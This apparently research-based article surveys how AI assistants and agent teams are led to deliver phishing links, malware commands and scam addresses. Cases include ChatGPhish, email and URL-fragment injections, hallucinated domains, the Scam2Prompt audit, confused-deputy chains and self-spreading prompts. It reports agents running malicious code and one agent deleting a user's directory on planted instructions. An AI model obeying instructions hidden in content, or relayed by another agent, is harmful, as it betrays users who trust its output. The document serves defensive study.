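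Ahmeti reported the problem to OpenAI in April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. According to Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), OpenAI first replied that it could not reproduce the behaviour. It then marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one. Ahmeti asked how his finding differed from the earlier one but received no answer. OpenAI had not fixed the problem when he published his findings on 29 May.

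CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the attack that same day. This suggests that the flaw existed and OpenAI's first reply was based on a failed test. A model's answers vary between runs, so one or two failures to reproduce an injection prove little. If the second reply was correct, OpenAI already knew about the problem from somebody else. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix since.

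In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti argues that this was "not fundamentally a model problem" but one of trust boundaries. It was already known that a web page could influence a model. The new finding was that ChatGPT displayed the page's links and pictures as if they were its own. He is right that OpenAI could solve the problem of the pictures and the unlabelled links without improving the model. His argument is weaker for the false alert. If the alert had no link and instead told the user to call a phone number, the application would render nothing dangerous, but the user could still end up talking to the attacker.

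### Emails, web addresses and generated pages

The Hacker News reports that Permiso had described a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot in March 2026. The attacker wrote instructions into an email, and when the recipient asked Copilot to summarize it, the summary could include the attacker's text and a link with a safe-looking label. KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker only needs Copilot "to speak with Copilot's voice".

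IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes a similar, earlier attack, reported in July 2025, in which an email with text in font size zero exploited a summary function to show the user a false security alert. Copilot can read an employee's Teams conversations as well as their email, and the Permiso researchers warned that an attacker could have it use this material to tailor its message to the victim. This would spare the attacker the research that traditional phishers have to do on their victims.

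An attacker can send an email directly to a chosen victim, but it has to pass spam filters, and many employees have been trained to spot suspicious messages. Ahmeti points out that a web page faces neither obstacle, since the user visits it voluntarily. However, the attacker has to wait for someone to open the page and ask for a summary.

HashJack, which the network security company Cato Networks published in November 2025, works even when the attacker does not control a page. A web address can end with a # sign and extra text, which normally tells the browser which part of a page to show. An attacker can write an instruction there, after the address of a genuine site, and share the link. Anyone who follows it arrives at the real site. The browser does not send the text after the # sign to the site's server, so the site's owner cannot see the instruction in the server's records. But an assistant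 in the browser may read it if the software includes the full address in the prompt.

Cato demonstrated HashJack on Perplexity's Comet browser, on Copilot in Edge and on Google's Gemini in Chrome. In one scenario, the assistant gave out a phone number for a fake support line. Microsoft and Perplexity changed their products in response, while Google classified the behaviour as intended. The usual advice to check which site a link leads to offers little protection against HashJack, because the site is genuine.

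An attacker can also have the assistant create the phishing page. In a demonstration from Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, the planted instruction was in a shared document or an email, and the user was looking for a product on Amazon. The assistant generated a page that resembled an Amazon checkout, with fields for a password and credit card details, and presented it as the answer to the user's question. The attacker had chosen the fields, and the assistant adapted the rest of the page to the request. When the user clicked the link in the answer, their computer downloaded the page as a file. A blocklist of malicious sites would have been of little use, because the fake shop was not on a website.

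Sometimes the attacker wants the user to approve something instead of visiting a page. The Hacker News describes an attack called WebPromptTrap on BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article led to a summary that persuaded the user to approve an authorisation step. The developers have since fixed this.

### Service chatbots that write to other people

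In all these attacks, the victim uses the assistant. But many companies run chatbots that can send email, and an attacker can use one to email people who have never used it. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti did this with customer-service chatbots. De Ceukelaire presented the results at the DEF CON security conference in 2026.

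Many of these chatbots can email customers a copy of their conversation. De Ceukelaire found that some do not properly check who is asking. He forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot treated his request as a genuine customer's. He then typed a simple instruction into the chat that got the chatbot to write what was in effect a phishing email and send it to someone else from the company's address.

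This reverses the roles in the Copilot case, since the attacker is the chatbot's user and the victim is a customer who receives an unexpected message. The message is convincing because the customer trusts the company rather than an AI assistant. The email comes from the company's own mail system, so a filter that looks for forged senders would not flag it. The attack required both that the model write what a stranger dictated and that the software around it send the text to an address the stranger had no right to use. A company could fix the software with an ordinary identity check, even if the model remained easy to manipulate.

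De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, by testing service chatbots over a few weekends without an automated scanner. The sum covers all his findings, not only the transcript trick, but it suggests that weaknesses in these systems were easy to find and that companies took them seriously.

### What criminals have tried

Researchers staged all of the attacks above, but criminals have also begun to hide instructions in emails. The email security company Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) that its analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages.

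In October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign designed to deceive both the person and the assistant, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. The message included the password to a locked attachment, a type of file that security software often cannot inspect. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

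The attacker in this campaign therefore wanted the assistant to make a recommendation, while the malicious file stayed in the original email. This gives the attacker a second chance with someone who ignored the message. Arntz describes the same risk, in which a user avoids a suspicious email, asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, and finds the email on a list of urgent tasks.

In another of Barracuda's examples, involving an invoice, hidden text instructed the summarising model to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed it would have sent money to the attacker. The attack did not need a link, so restricting which links an application may display would not have helped. Arntz observes that the attacker is trying to turn a fraudulent request into the assistant's own recommendation. The employee might have questioned the request in the supplier's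 email, but a task from the assistant can look as though it has already been checked.

These emails prove that criminals are trying the method, but not that it works. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the descriptions only cover what the instructions could make an assistant do. The evidence on a related trick is similar. Sublime Security, another email security company, found phishing emails with hidden newsletters or even an entire romance novel, which the attackers presumably added so that an AI-based spam filter would classify the message as harmless. Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but that "we did not see it work".

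The scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, which found one injection per hundred thousand addresses, gives a rough idea of the danger from web pages. At that rate, someone who had an assistant summarise twenty random pages a day would come across an injection about every fourteen years. Some people will face a much higher risk, because real users do not choose pages at random and an attacker can try to get a poisoned page into the results for a popular search. Many of the injections in the scan may have had nothing to do with links. Still, the figure suggests that for now an ordinary user is more likely to meet a planted instruction in an email, which the attacker can send to them directly.

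### Shared conversations and fake models

The best-documented harm came from conversations with ChatGPT and Grok that attackers made public, a method that uses no hidden instructions. The security company Huntress reported these attacks in December 2025. *Hackers Used ChatGPT And Grok To Seed Malicious Terminal Commands* (Divya, 2025) explains that the attacker had a chatbot produce a command for a common task, such as freeing disk space on a Mac, then published the conversation and pushed it up in Google's results. People who searched for help found what looked like ordinary advice from a well-known chatbot. Some pasted the command into their terminal, a window for typing commands, and it installed malware called AMOS.

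This is still a misdirection attack, although the attacker talks to the model and the recipient is a stranger who reads the conversation later. The attacker has a great advantage here because they can try as often as necessary and publish only the conversation that worked, so every reader sees the successful answer. In a ChatGPhish attack, by contrast, the model has to follow the instruction again for each victim.

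In a campaign that Huntress uncovered in 2026, attackers used ChatGPT's Custom GPT feature, which lets users set up their own version of the chatbot with a name and instructions. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the attackers named their chatbot "Plus 5.6" to make it look like an official OpenAI model. The chatbot was on the real ChatGPT website, but it sent users to another site, where a fake security check told them to run a command on their Windows computer. The command could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

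Here the attacker wrote the bot's standing instructions and so had the operator's role in the conversation. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have sent users to the fake check, because it is supposed to follow the operator's instructions. Better resistance to prompt injection would therefore not be enough to prevent this attack. OpenAI would have to vet the bots on its site or recognise the malicious link.

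### Whether people follow the output

There is little direct evidence of how often people act on such output. Geiping and colleagues left the question open in 2024, and Greshake and colleagues had already called for user studies to measure how deceptive the different attacks are. Greshake and colleagues cited evidence that a chatbot's advice can affect people's judgement even when they know it comes from a chatbot. That makes it plausible that people would follow a malicious link, but advice on a question of judgement is quite different from a request to log in or run a command.

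The AMOS infections show that some people follow a chatbot's instructions. Microsoft has also seen victims download malware from sites that chatbots recommended, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*. But counting victims doesn't measure how often readers follow such instructions, because ten infections could come from twelve readers or from ten thousand.

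A rate from one of these campaigns might not apply to the others either. Someone who searches for a way to free disk space wants a command, and the shared conversation contains one. Divya adds that people have seen technology creators recommend similar commands, so pasting one feels normal. Someone who asks for a summary of a software project might find a security alert at the end strange, because they haven't asked about their account. The malicious reference among genuine ones is closer to the disk-space case, because the user expects links there.

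Security practitioners tend to assume that people trust assistants too much. Apollo Raines, who develops a tool for reviewing code, told Arntz that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". This is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, and many of the people who make it sell security products. The criminals behind the fake ChatGPT model evidently made a similar guess.

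An experiment could give randomly chosen groups the same malicious link in an email, on a web page or in an assistant's summary, and compare how many people click. It would also have to include harmless links, because people often ask for a summary to avoid opening the original and may click on few links of any kind. A low click rate on the malicious link alone would not show that they had spotted it.

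## Malicious links that nobody forced

A chatbot can also give out a malicious link when the user's question is innocent and nobody has planted an instruction. It can invent an address that sounds right, repeat one from its training data, or find one on a page that criminals have promoted.

| Where the address comes from | What the criminal does | Is it a misdirection attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents it | Nothing beforehand, but may register the address later | No |
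| The model repeats it from training data | Publishes scam pages, which end up in the training data | Yes, if the criminal aimed the pages at models |
| The chatbot finds it in a live search | Promotes a scam page in search results | Yes, if the criminal aimed the page at models |

A model can invent an address without anyone forcing it to. A criminal who writes pages for models to pick up does manipulate them, but with a false claim rather than a command, and the model passes the claim on as it would anything else in its sources. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in web pages could repeat it. This method gives the criminal less control, because they cannot choose who receives the link or when.

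### Invented addresses

Companies often build web addresses from their name and a word such as "login", so a model that has not memorised the real address can still write one that looks right.

Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes a test by Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites. In results published on 1 July 2025, its researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands. They used everyday wording, for instance that they had lost their bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. (A domain is the part of an address that someone registers, and one domain can have many hostnames.) Of the 97 domains:

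- 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or without active content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses.

Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so its numbers do not support Rashid's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand does not own. If 20 people ask about the same bank, 18 get the right address, and the other two get two different wrong ones, two thirds of the domains are wrong but only a tenth of the users get a wrong address. Netcraft did not publish the share of wrong answers.

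Small banks and credit unions did worse than global brands. Rashid's explanation is that models have seen less text about them in training.

### Registering an address that a model invented

An unregistered address leads to a harmless error page, but domains are cheap and go to the first buyer. A criminal can ask a model the same questions, note which unregistered domains it repeatedly gives, and buy one. The model's links to that domain then lead to the criminal's site, without any change to the model. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) adds that a new domain has no reputation, so filters that rely on past reports of abuse let it through.

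The name "phantom squatting" comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37% led nowhere, and 0.61% were already recorded as malicious. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers wrote prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept that a service exists if the question assumes it. For example, one prompt asked for the test version of a postal marketplace's payment system.

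Unit 42 counts about 250,000 unregistered domains among the results. But in its own breakdown, only about 87,630 of the dead addresses had an invented domain, and the rest were false pages or subdomains on existing domains. Those 87,630 addresses cannot contain 250,000 different domains, so Unit 42 must have used a looser definition for one of the two counts.

The team then watched for new registrations. On 8 March 2026, its models had produced a domain resembling a national postal service's marketplace. A criminal registered it 23 days later and put up a phishing site. In another case the gap was 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app.

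These cases show that criminals and models produce the same domain names, but not that the criminals got the names from a model. Anyone who wants a believable fake address will combine a brand with an obvious word, and a very long watch list will contain some of those addresses. One of Unit 42's own examples supports this explanation, because a criminal registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the team's models produced it. Unit 42 gives no count of victims who reached any of these sites through a chatbot.

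Research on software gives a better idea of how often people register invented names. Programmers install packages (ready-made code) by name from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected invented names from nearly 200,000 pieces of code by five frontier models of 2026. All five models invented 104 of the same names. A list of the names was accidentally public for six months. In that time, people registered about 1% of the listed names, the same rate as for unlisted names.

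Criminals therefore did not rush to use a free list of targets, but the danger is real. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, and after Churilov's tests someone registered another of the names and used it for malware.

A criminal may need to register only a few names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examines GitHub, a site where programmers publish projects under a username. When asked for a popular recent project, models often got the username wrong. In 26 of 60 combinations of project and model, a single wrong username accounted for more than half of the responses. Some of these usernames are already taken. A criminal who registered the free username that models gave most often for a project would have owned the account named in 9% to 35% of the wrong answers, depending on the project.

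### The theft of $2,500

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency by running code that the chatbot wrote. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the case from the published conversation. The user wanted a script to buy a token on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. ChatGPT's first attempts were harmless. Then the user specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform.

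Pump.fun had no official interface through which programs could trade. Scammers had set up a fake one, and ChatGPT's new script used it. The script sent the scammers the user's private key, the secret code that controls a wallet. Errors kept the script from running at first, and the user needed several rounds with ChatGPT to fix them. Within 30 minutes of the first successful run, the wallet was empty.

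The scammers had promoted their interface on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites that programmers trust. Its documentation contained almost the same words as the user's request. No official interface existed, so few other pages could have matched the request as closely.

Rashid, describing the same campaign, reports that the scammers ran several GitHub accounts with detailed profiles and believable coding activity. Netcraft thinks they designed these accounts to get into training data. Netcraft also found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of having been written with AI coding tools. Those projects can become training data for later models.

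If the scammers were targeting models, their pages were a carrier and the theft was a misdirection attack. It is less clear how the address reached ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of contaminated training data, but do not show that the model had memorised the address rather than found it in a search.

Poisoning training data is slow and uncertain for an attacker. The planted pages have to get past the developer's filtering, and they have no effect until a new model comes out. But that model can then give the address to anyone who asks the right question, and deleting the original pages does not remove it from the model. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a search engine, which can drop a harmful page from its results.

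### The Scam2Prompt audit

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the theft was a rare accident. Their audit turns known scam sites into ordinary programming requests:

1. Start with two public lists of scam addresses, which together have about 307,000 entries. The researchers could still read 28,570 of the pages.
2. Give the visible text of each page to a language model, which writes short coding requests that are likely to lead another model to that page.
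3. Have four models write code for each request. The four were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.
4. Extract every web address from the code and check it with three services that detect malicious sites. One alarm is enough to count the program as malicious.
5. Have three of the researchers check that the requests behind malicious code look like normal developers' work.

Three models wrote the requests, about 265,000 in total. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

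The requests contained no trick or hidden instruction, but 4.24% is not the rate programmers would see in daily work. Every request was based on a scam page and used that page's vocabulary, and some named the scam site. Most programming questions have nothing to do with such pages.

Chen and colleagues conclude that scams have contaminated the training data of all four models. They note that the models had 2,029 malicious domains in common even though three different companies trained them. But the models also received the same requests, and Unit 42 found that different models often invent the same domain, so some of the overlap could come from similar guesses.

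In one *Scam2Prompt* example, the request was for a script that used a Bitcoin service whose name was itself a web domain. The models took the domain from the request and added typical endings or prefixes such as "api". One model wrote in a code comment that it had assumed the address. A model could produce this answer without having seen the scam in training. The audit therefore shows that models put malicious addresses into code, but it does not separate memorised addresses from guesses.

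### Why 47.3% is not a base rate

The researchers next built a benchmark, a fixed set of test requests, for newer models. They began with the 3,150 requests for which all four original models had written malicious code, about 1.2% of the total. They kept all 1,159 that did not name a known scam address and a random 400 of those that did. After a manual check, 1,377 requests remained, of which 342 named a scam address. About half concerned cryptocurrency, and the rest covered subjects such as online shopping and finance.

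Seven models from 2025 wrote malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests.

| Model | Malicious code, share of all requests | Requests refused by the content filter | Malicious code, share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
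| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

The benchmark consists only of requests on which four earlier models had all failed, so its results should not be read as a tenfold rise from 4.24%. Chen and colleagues describe them as stress-test rates. They show that newer models still fail on many of the hardest cases, and they can be used to compare models. They cannot show how often a programmer will receive a malicious address, or whether models are getting worse.

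GPT-4o had failed on all 1,377 requests, because the researchers included only requests on which it failed. When they repeated the test in November 2025, it failed on 50.04% of them. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. But some drop is likely even without an update, because a model's answers vary and GPT-4o may have failed on some of the requests only by chance the first time.

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusals. On the 637 requests for which all seven models completed a program, it wrote malicious code 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 25.6% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant. All seven models are now more than a year old, and the results may not apply to their successors.

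### Guardrails and web search

A guardrail is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks a request or an answer for harmful content. Chen and colleagues ran three guardrails on the malicious code from the benchmark. Nvidia's guardrail caught between 0% and 0.7% of it, depending on which model wrote the code. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the 3,452 malicious outputs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 8.43%, but it also flagged 6.4% of the requests, which the researchers had judged ordinary.

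These guardrails check text for content such as violence, fraud or malware. Code that sends a payment to a web address looks the same whether the address belongs to a bank or a thief, so a guardrail cannot detect the theft without information about who owns the address.

A web search can supply some of that knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe. The share of malicious programs fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. In many of the remaining cases, the search found nothing or found pages that did not clearly identify the site as a scam. Sometimes the model had the evidence but used the address anyway. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the addresses in finished code with lists of known scams, which would not depend on the model's judgement.

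### Pages that criminals promote

Search also creates a new risk, because the results may include scams. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a newer test from June 2026, in which the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Malicious sites accounted for 0.28% of the links and appeared in 1.7% of the answers. Perplexity linked to malicious sites more often than any of the others.

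Unlike the links in the 2025 test, these led to sites that criminals were already running. The first link in one Copilot answer went to a phishing page that imitated the login page of Wells Fargo, an American bank. Netcraft sees a shift from invented addresses to real scam pages. However, the earlier test counted domains from models without web search, while the newer one counted answers and links from search products. The difference may therefore come from the products rather than a change over time, and models without search may still invent addresses.

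Criminals have long manipulated search engines to promote their pages, and some now write pages specifically for AI search. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study that found that AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional manipulation, but that techniques designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Manipulating the answers can also be very easy. In February 2026, a journalist used a single page on his own website to get several major search products to call him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs.

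Shopping questions seem to be riskier than questions about logins. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test by the company Podqi covering about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi's definition of a risky site is broad and includes shops that sell imitations, so these rates are not comparable with Netcraft's 1.7%. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. The results were worst for smaller brands.

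As with Pump.fun, scammers benefit when no genuine answer exists. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* describes fake shops using the name of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The company went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website, but people kept looking for its products. ChatGPT recommended the fake shops to users who asked for popular bags. Anna Jones of Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, thought poisoned training data might be responsible. Live search seems more likely if the scammers built the shops after the company collapsed, because the pages would have had little time to get into a model's training data.

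### Microsoft's case of fake utilities

Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign in May that combined search manipulation with chatbot recommendations. The criminals imitated free programs such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor, which check a computer's hardware. Owners of powerful graphics cards often install such tools, and the criminals wanted to use those cards to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026.

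The download contained the genuine program and a malicious file. When the user started the program, the file secretly installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate tool for controlling a computer remotely. The criminals then used it to install their mining software. They could also have used it to steal data or install ransomware.

Microsoft's account of how victims found the sites is mostly about ordinary search engines, whose results the criminals had manipulated. Microsoft had less evidence that chatbots also led people there. In April 2026, it saw reports that users who asked chatbots where to download software may have received links to the malicious domains. Records on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and addresses, also suggested that some visitors had come from chatbots. Microsoft published one example of such an answer, but it did not name the chatbot or say how many victims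 had come from chatbots. TechRadar described victims downloading malware on a chatbot's recommendation, which is a stronger claim than Microsoft made.

Nobody has shown how the sites got into the answers. Microsoft considers the pattern consistent with poisoned AI search results, which would mean that the chatbots found the pages in a live search. This would be a misdirection attack only if the criminals targeted chatbots deliberately. They may instead have promoted the pages for ordinary search engines, and the chatbots may have picked them up.

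## Instructions passed from one model to another

In many applications, a model's output goes first to another model, called a downstream model. A person might ignore a malicious link or command, miss it while skimming a long report, or find it odd and ask a colleague about it. The downstream model processes every word, including text too small or too pale for a person to see. Its developer may have told it to carry out the first model's requests, and it may have permissions that the first model lacks. An attacker who can reach only a model with few permissions can therefore try to make it pass an instruction to one with more.

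### One message through three agents

Suppose a company's assistant consists of three agents. The mail reader can only open emails and report on them. The planner decides what needs doing and assigns tasks. The command runner can run programs on the company's server. An attacker sends an invoice with a hidden note claiming that the invoice opens only in a certain viewer, which is actually malware.

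1. The mail reader includes the note in its report to the planner. The claim came from an unknown sender, but the planner receives it from a colleague.
2. The planner wants to get the invoice paid, so it tells the command runner to install the viewer. The claim has become an order.
3. The command runner receives this order from the agent whose orders it is supposed to follow. It has permission to install software, and it does so.

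In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker's text is part of the added data, *d*, when the mail reader receives it, but has the role of the user's message, *u*, when it reaches the command runner. The command runner never receives the email, so nothing in its input shows that a stranger wrote the original claim.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that a single-model system cannot fail this way, because the failure requires messages between agents, shared trust and unchecked handovers. But the attack can also fail at each handover. The mail reader may leave the note out of its report, or the planner may flag it as odd that an invoice needs special software.

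### Experiments on trust between agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They changed the default settings as little as possible. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page. Opening the page led the system to download and run a file containing code that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

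Most versions of the attack used a fake error message with the false claim that the file had to be run before it could be read. Agents pass error messages to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, so that it can try another approach. Here the orchestrator had the file run. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, a long-standing computer security term for a program being tricked into misusing its legitimate permissions.

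Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the fake error, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. The averages for individual models were somewhat higher, at about 49% to 77%. Three older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, but this doesn't show that the systems resist indirect prompt injection in general, since the fake error was itself an instruction planted in outside content.

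Multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran it 58% to 90% of the time when they visited a malicious web page.

One agent's refusal did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran the program.

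In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of getting a model to install malware. Of the 18 models tested, 17 were vulnerable when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it came from hidden text in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent that had read such a document.

The 100% for the third route is the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers tried six wordings, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. Across all combinations of model and wording, the malware ran in about three quarters of cases when the instruction came from the user, in just under 60% when it was in a document, and in just over 80% when another agent passed it on. The table shows how many of the six wordings worked on some of the models.

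| Model | Sent by the user | Hidden in a document | Passed on by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The models that had been most careful with users and documents lost most of their caution when the request came from an agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, but the wording of the request could also explain the result. In the first two routes, pushy text surrounded the command, such as a demand to run it immediately without asking. The first agent removed this text and forwarded only the command, so the second agent may have complied because the warning signs were gone, regardless of who sent it. The researchers did not test the bare command coming from a user, which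 they would have needed to do to separate the two explanations.

One objection to both experiments is that their set-ups were too permissive. Lupinacci and colleagues gave the second agent full access to a terminal and only a brief request to work "efficiently and securely". To partly address this, they repeated the test on three models with a tool that was only meant to check whether another computer responds. A single agent could still be tricked into including the malicious command in its input to this tool. The attack failed in the two-agent system because the second agent took only the computer's address from the message and ignored the rest. But this protection depended on the tool being very narrow. When the researchers gave the second agent a file-search tool that could also run other programs, the attack worked again on all three models.

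### Prompts that copy themselves

An instruction passed along a chain of agents normally stops at the last one, but it can spread further if it includes a request to be sent on. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with an assistant that could read email and look up contacts. When the user asked it to check for new messages, it read one that contained an instruction to email everyone in the address book and include the same instruction, and it did so. The mail program was a mock-up. The researchers gave the model the email as a system prompt, which probably made the attack easier, because a real application would not give a stranger's email that much authority.

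Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into Morris II, named after a computer worm that spread across the internet in 1988. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that their text had three parts: a jailbreak to make the model give the text priority, an instruction to repeat the text in the answer, and the harmful task, such as adding private data to the email.

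The attack targeted an assistant that stores incoming emails and retrieves relevant ones when it drafts a reply. A poisoned email could sit in storage until the user wrote about a related subject. The assistant would then copy the poisoned text into the new message, and the next recipient's assistant would store it. In a simulation with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration.

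Cohen and colleagues also hid such prompts in images. According to IBM's *Peneliti mengembangkan 'worm' AI berbahaya yang menargetkan sistem AI generatif*, they tested models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and the open model LLaVA, but never a publicly available email assistant. These models are now outdated. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tried self-copying prompts on teams of agents. Triedman and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, these prompts led to harmful actions in over 80% of cases. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, the more capable models carried out the attack more effectively.

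### When an instruction spreads

A self-copying prompt spreads if each infected assistant infects more than one new assistant on average. Suppose the malicious email in the three-agent example contains an order to send a copy to 20 people, who all use the same kind of assistant. The numbers here are invented. The mail reader passes the order on with a probability of 0.3, the planner turns it into a task with a probability of 0.5, and the command runner sends the emails with a probability of 0.8. The order survives all three steps with a probability of

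$$p = 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.12$$

and the average number of new infections is

$$R = 20 \times 0.12 = 2.4$$

The fifth generation would contain about 80 infected assistants on average. If the order survived only 3% of the time, *R* would be 0.6 and the outbreak would die out after an average of 1.5 further infections. The break-even point is a survival rate of 5%.

A defender can get from 12% to 3% without a perfect barrier by halving the probability at two of the three steps, for instance by lowering the mail reader's from 0.3 to 0.15 and the planner's from 0.5 to 0.25. Alternatively, limiting the assistant to eight copies would keep the expected number of successful copies below one, since 8 × 0.12 is 0.96.

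The calculation assumes that:

- each probability already takes into account that the earlier steps succeeded, and stays the same in every generation.
- every copy reaches a new assistant, which reads it.
- the copies are exact.
- nobody notices and intervenes.

Real contacts overlap, so many copies would go to assistants that already had one. People also use different assistants, and if half of the 20 recipients used an immune model, *R* would fall to 1.2. *R* is also only an average, so even at 2.4, about one outbreak in ten would die out by chance if the 20 copies succeeded or failed independently.

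### Tests with models from 2026

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well instructions spread between newer models. Its experiments used a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Two agents at a time could exchange messages, and then the software erased their conversation and kept only their files. One of these files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and goals. The agent can edit it, and the software inserts it into the system prompt at the start of every session.

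The instructions were to perform one of four actions and recruit the next agent. The actions were writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly marking the user's code, deleting files from the user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. The researchers had a language model write and improve the texts over many rounds, keeping those that spread best. They planted the text in the first agent's SOUL.md themselves, so the experiment measured how the text spread after a successful attack and did not test how an attacker would get in.

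All four texts spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 88% of the attempts to pass a text on, the infected agent had saved it in SOUL.md, and 55% of these attempts infected the next agent. Agents that had saved it in another file succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried. Saving the text in SOUL.md worked better because it made a stranger's message part of the agent's system prompt, the text with the highest authority. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an instruction tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infecting each one. At 55%, each agent needs to meet only two others.

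Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that in longer tests, all four texts survived 20 handovers, and some changed and became more infectious. The agents' actions were sometimes destructive. In one run, Haiku 4.5 deleted a directory with login details and code projects, acting on the text's claim that a previous user had left a mess on a shared machine. However, agents followed the order to run the installation script less exactly than the other orders, because some inspected the script first.

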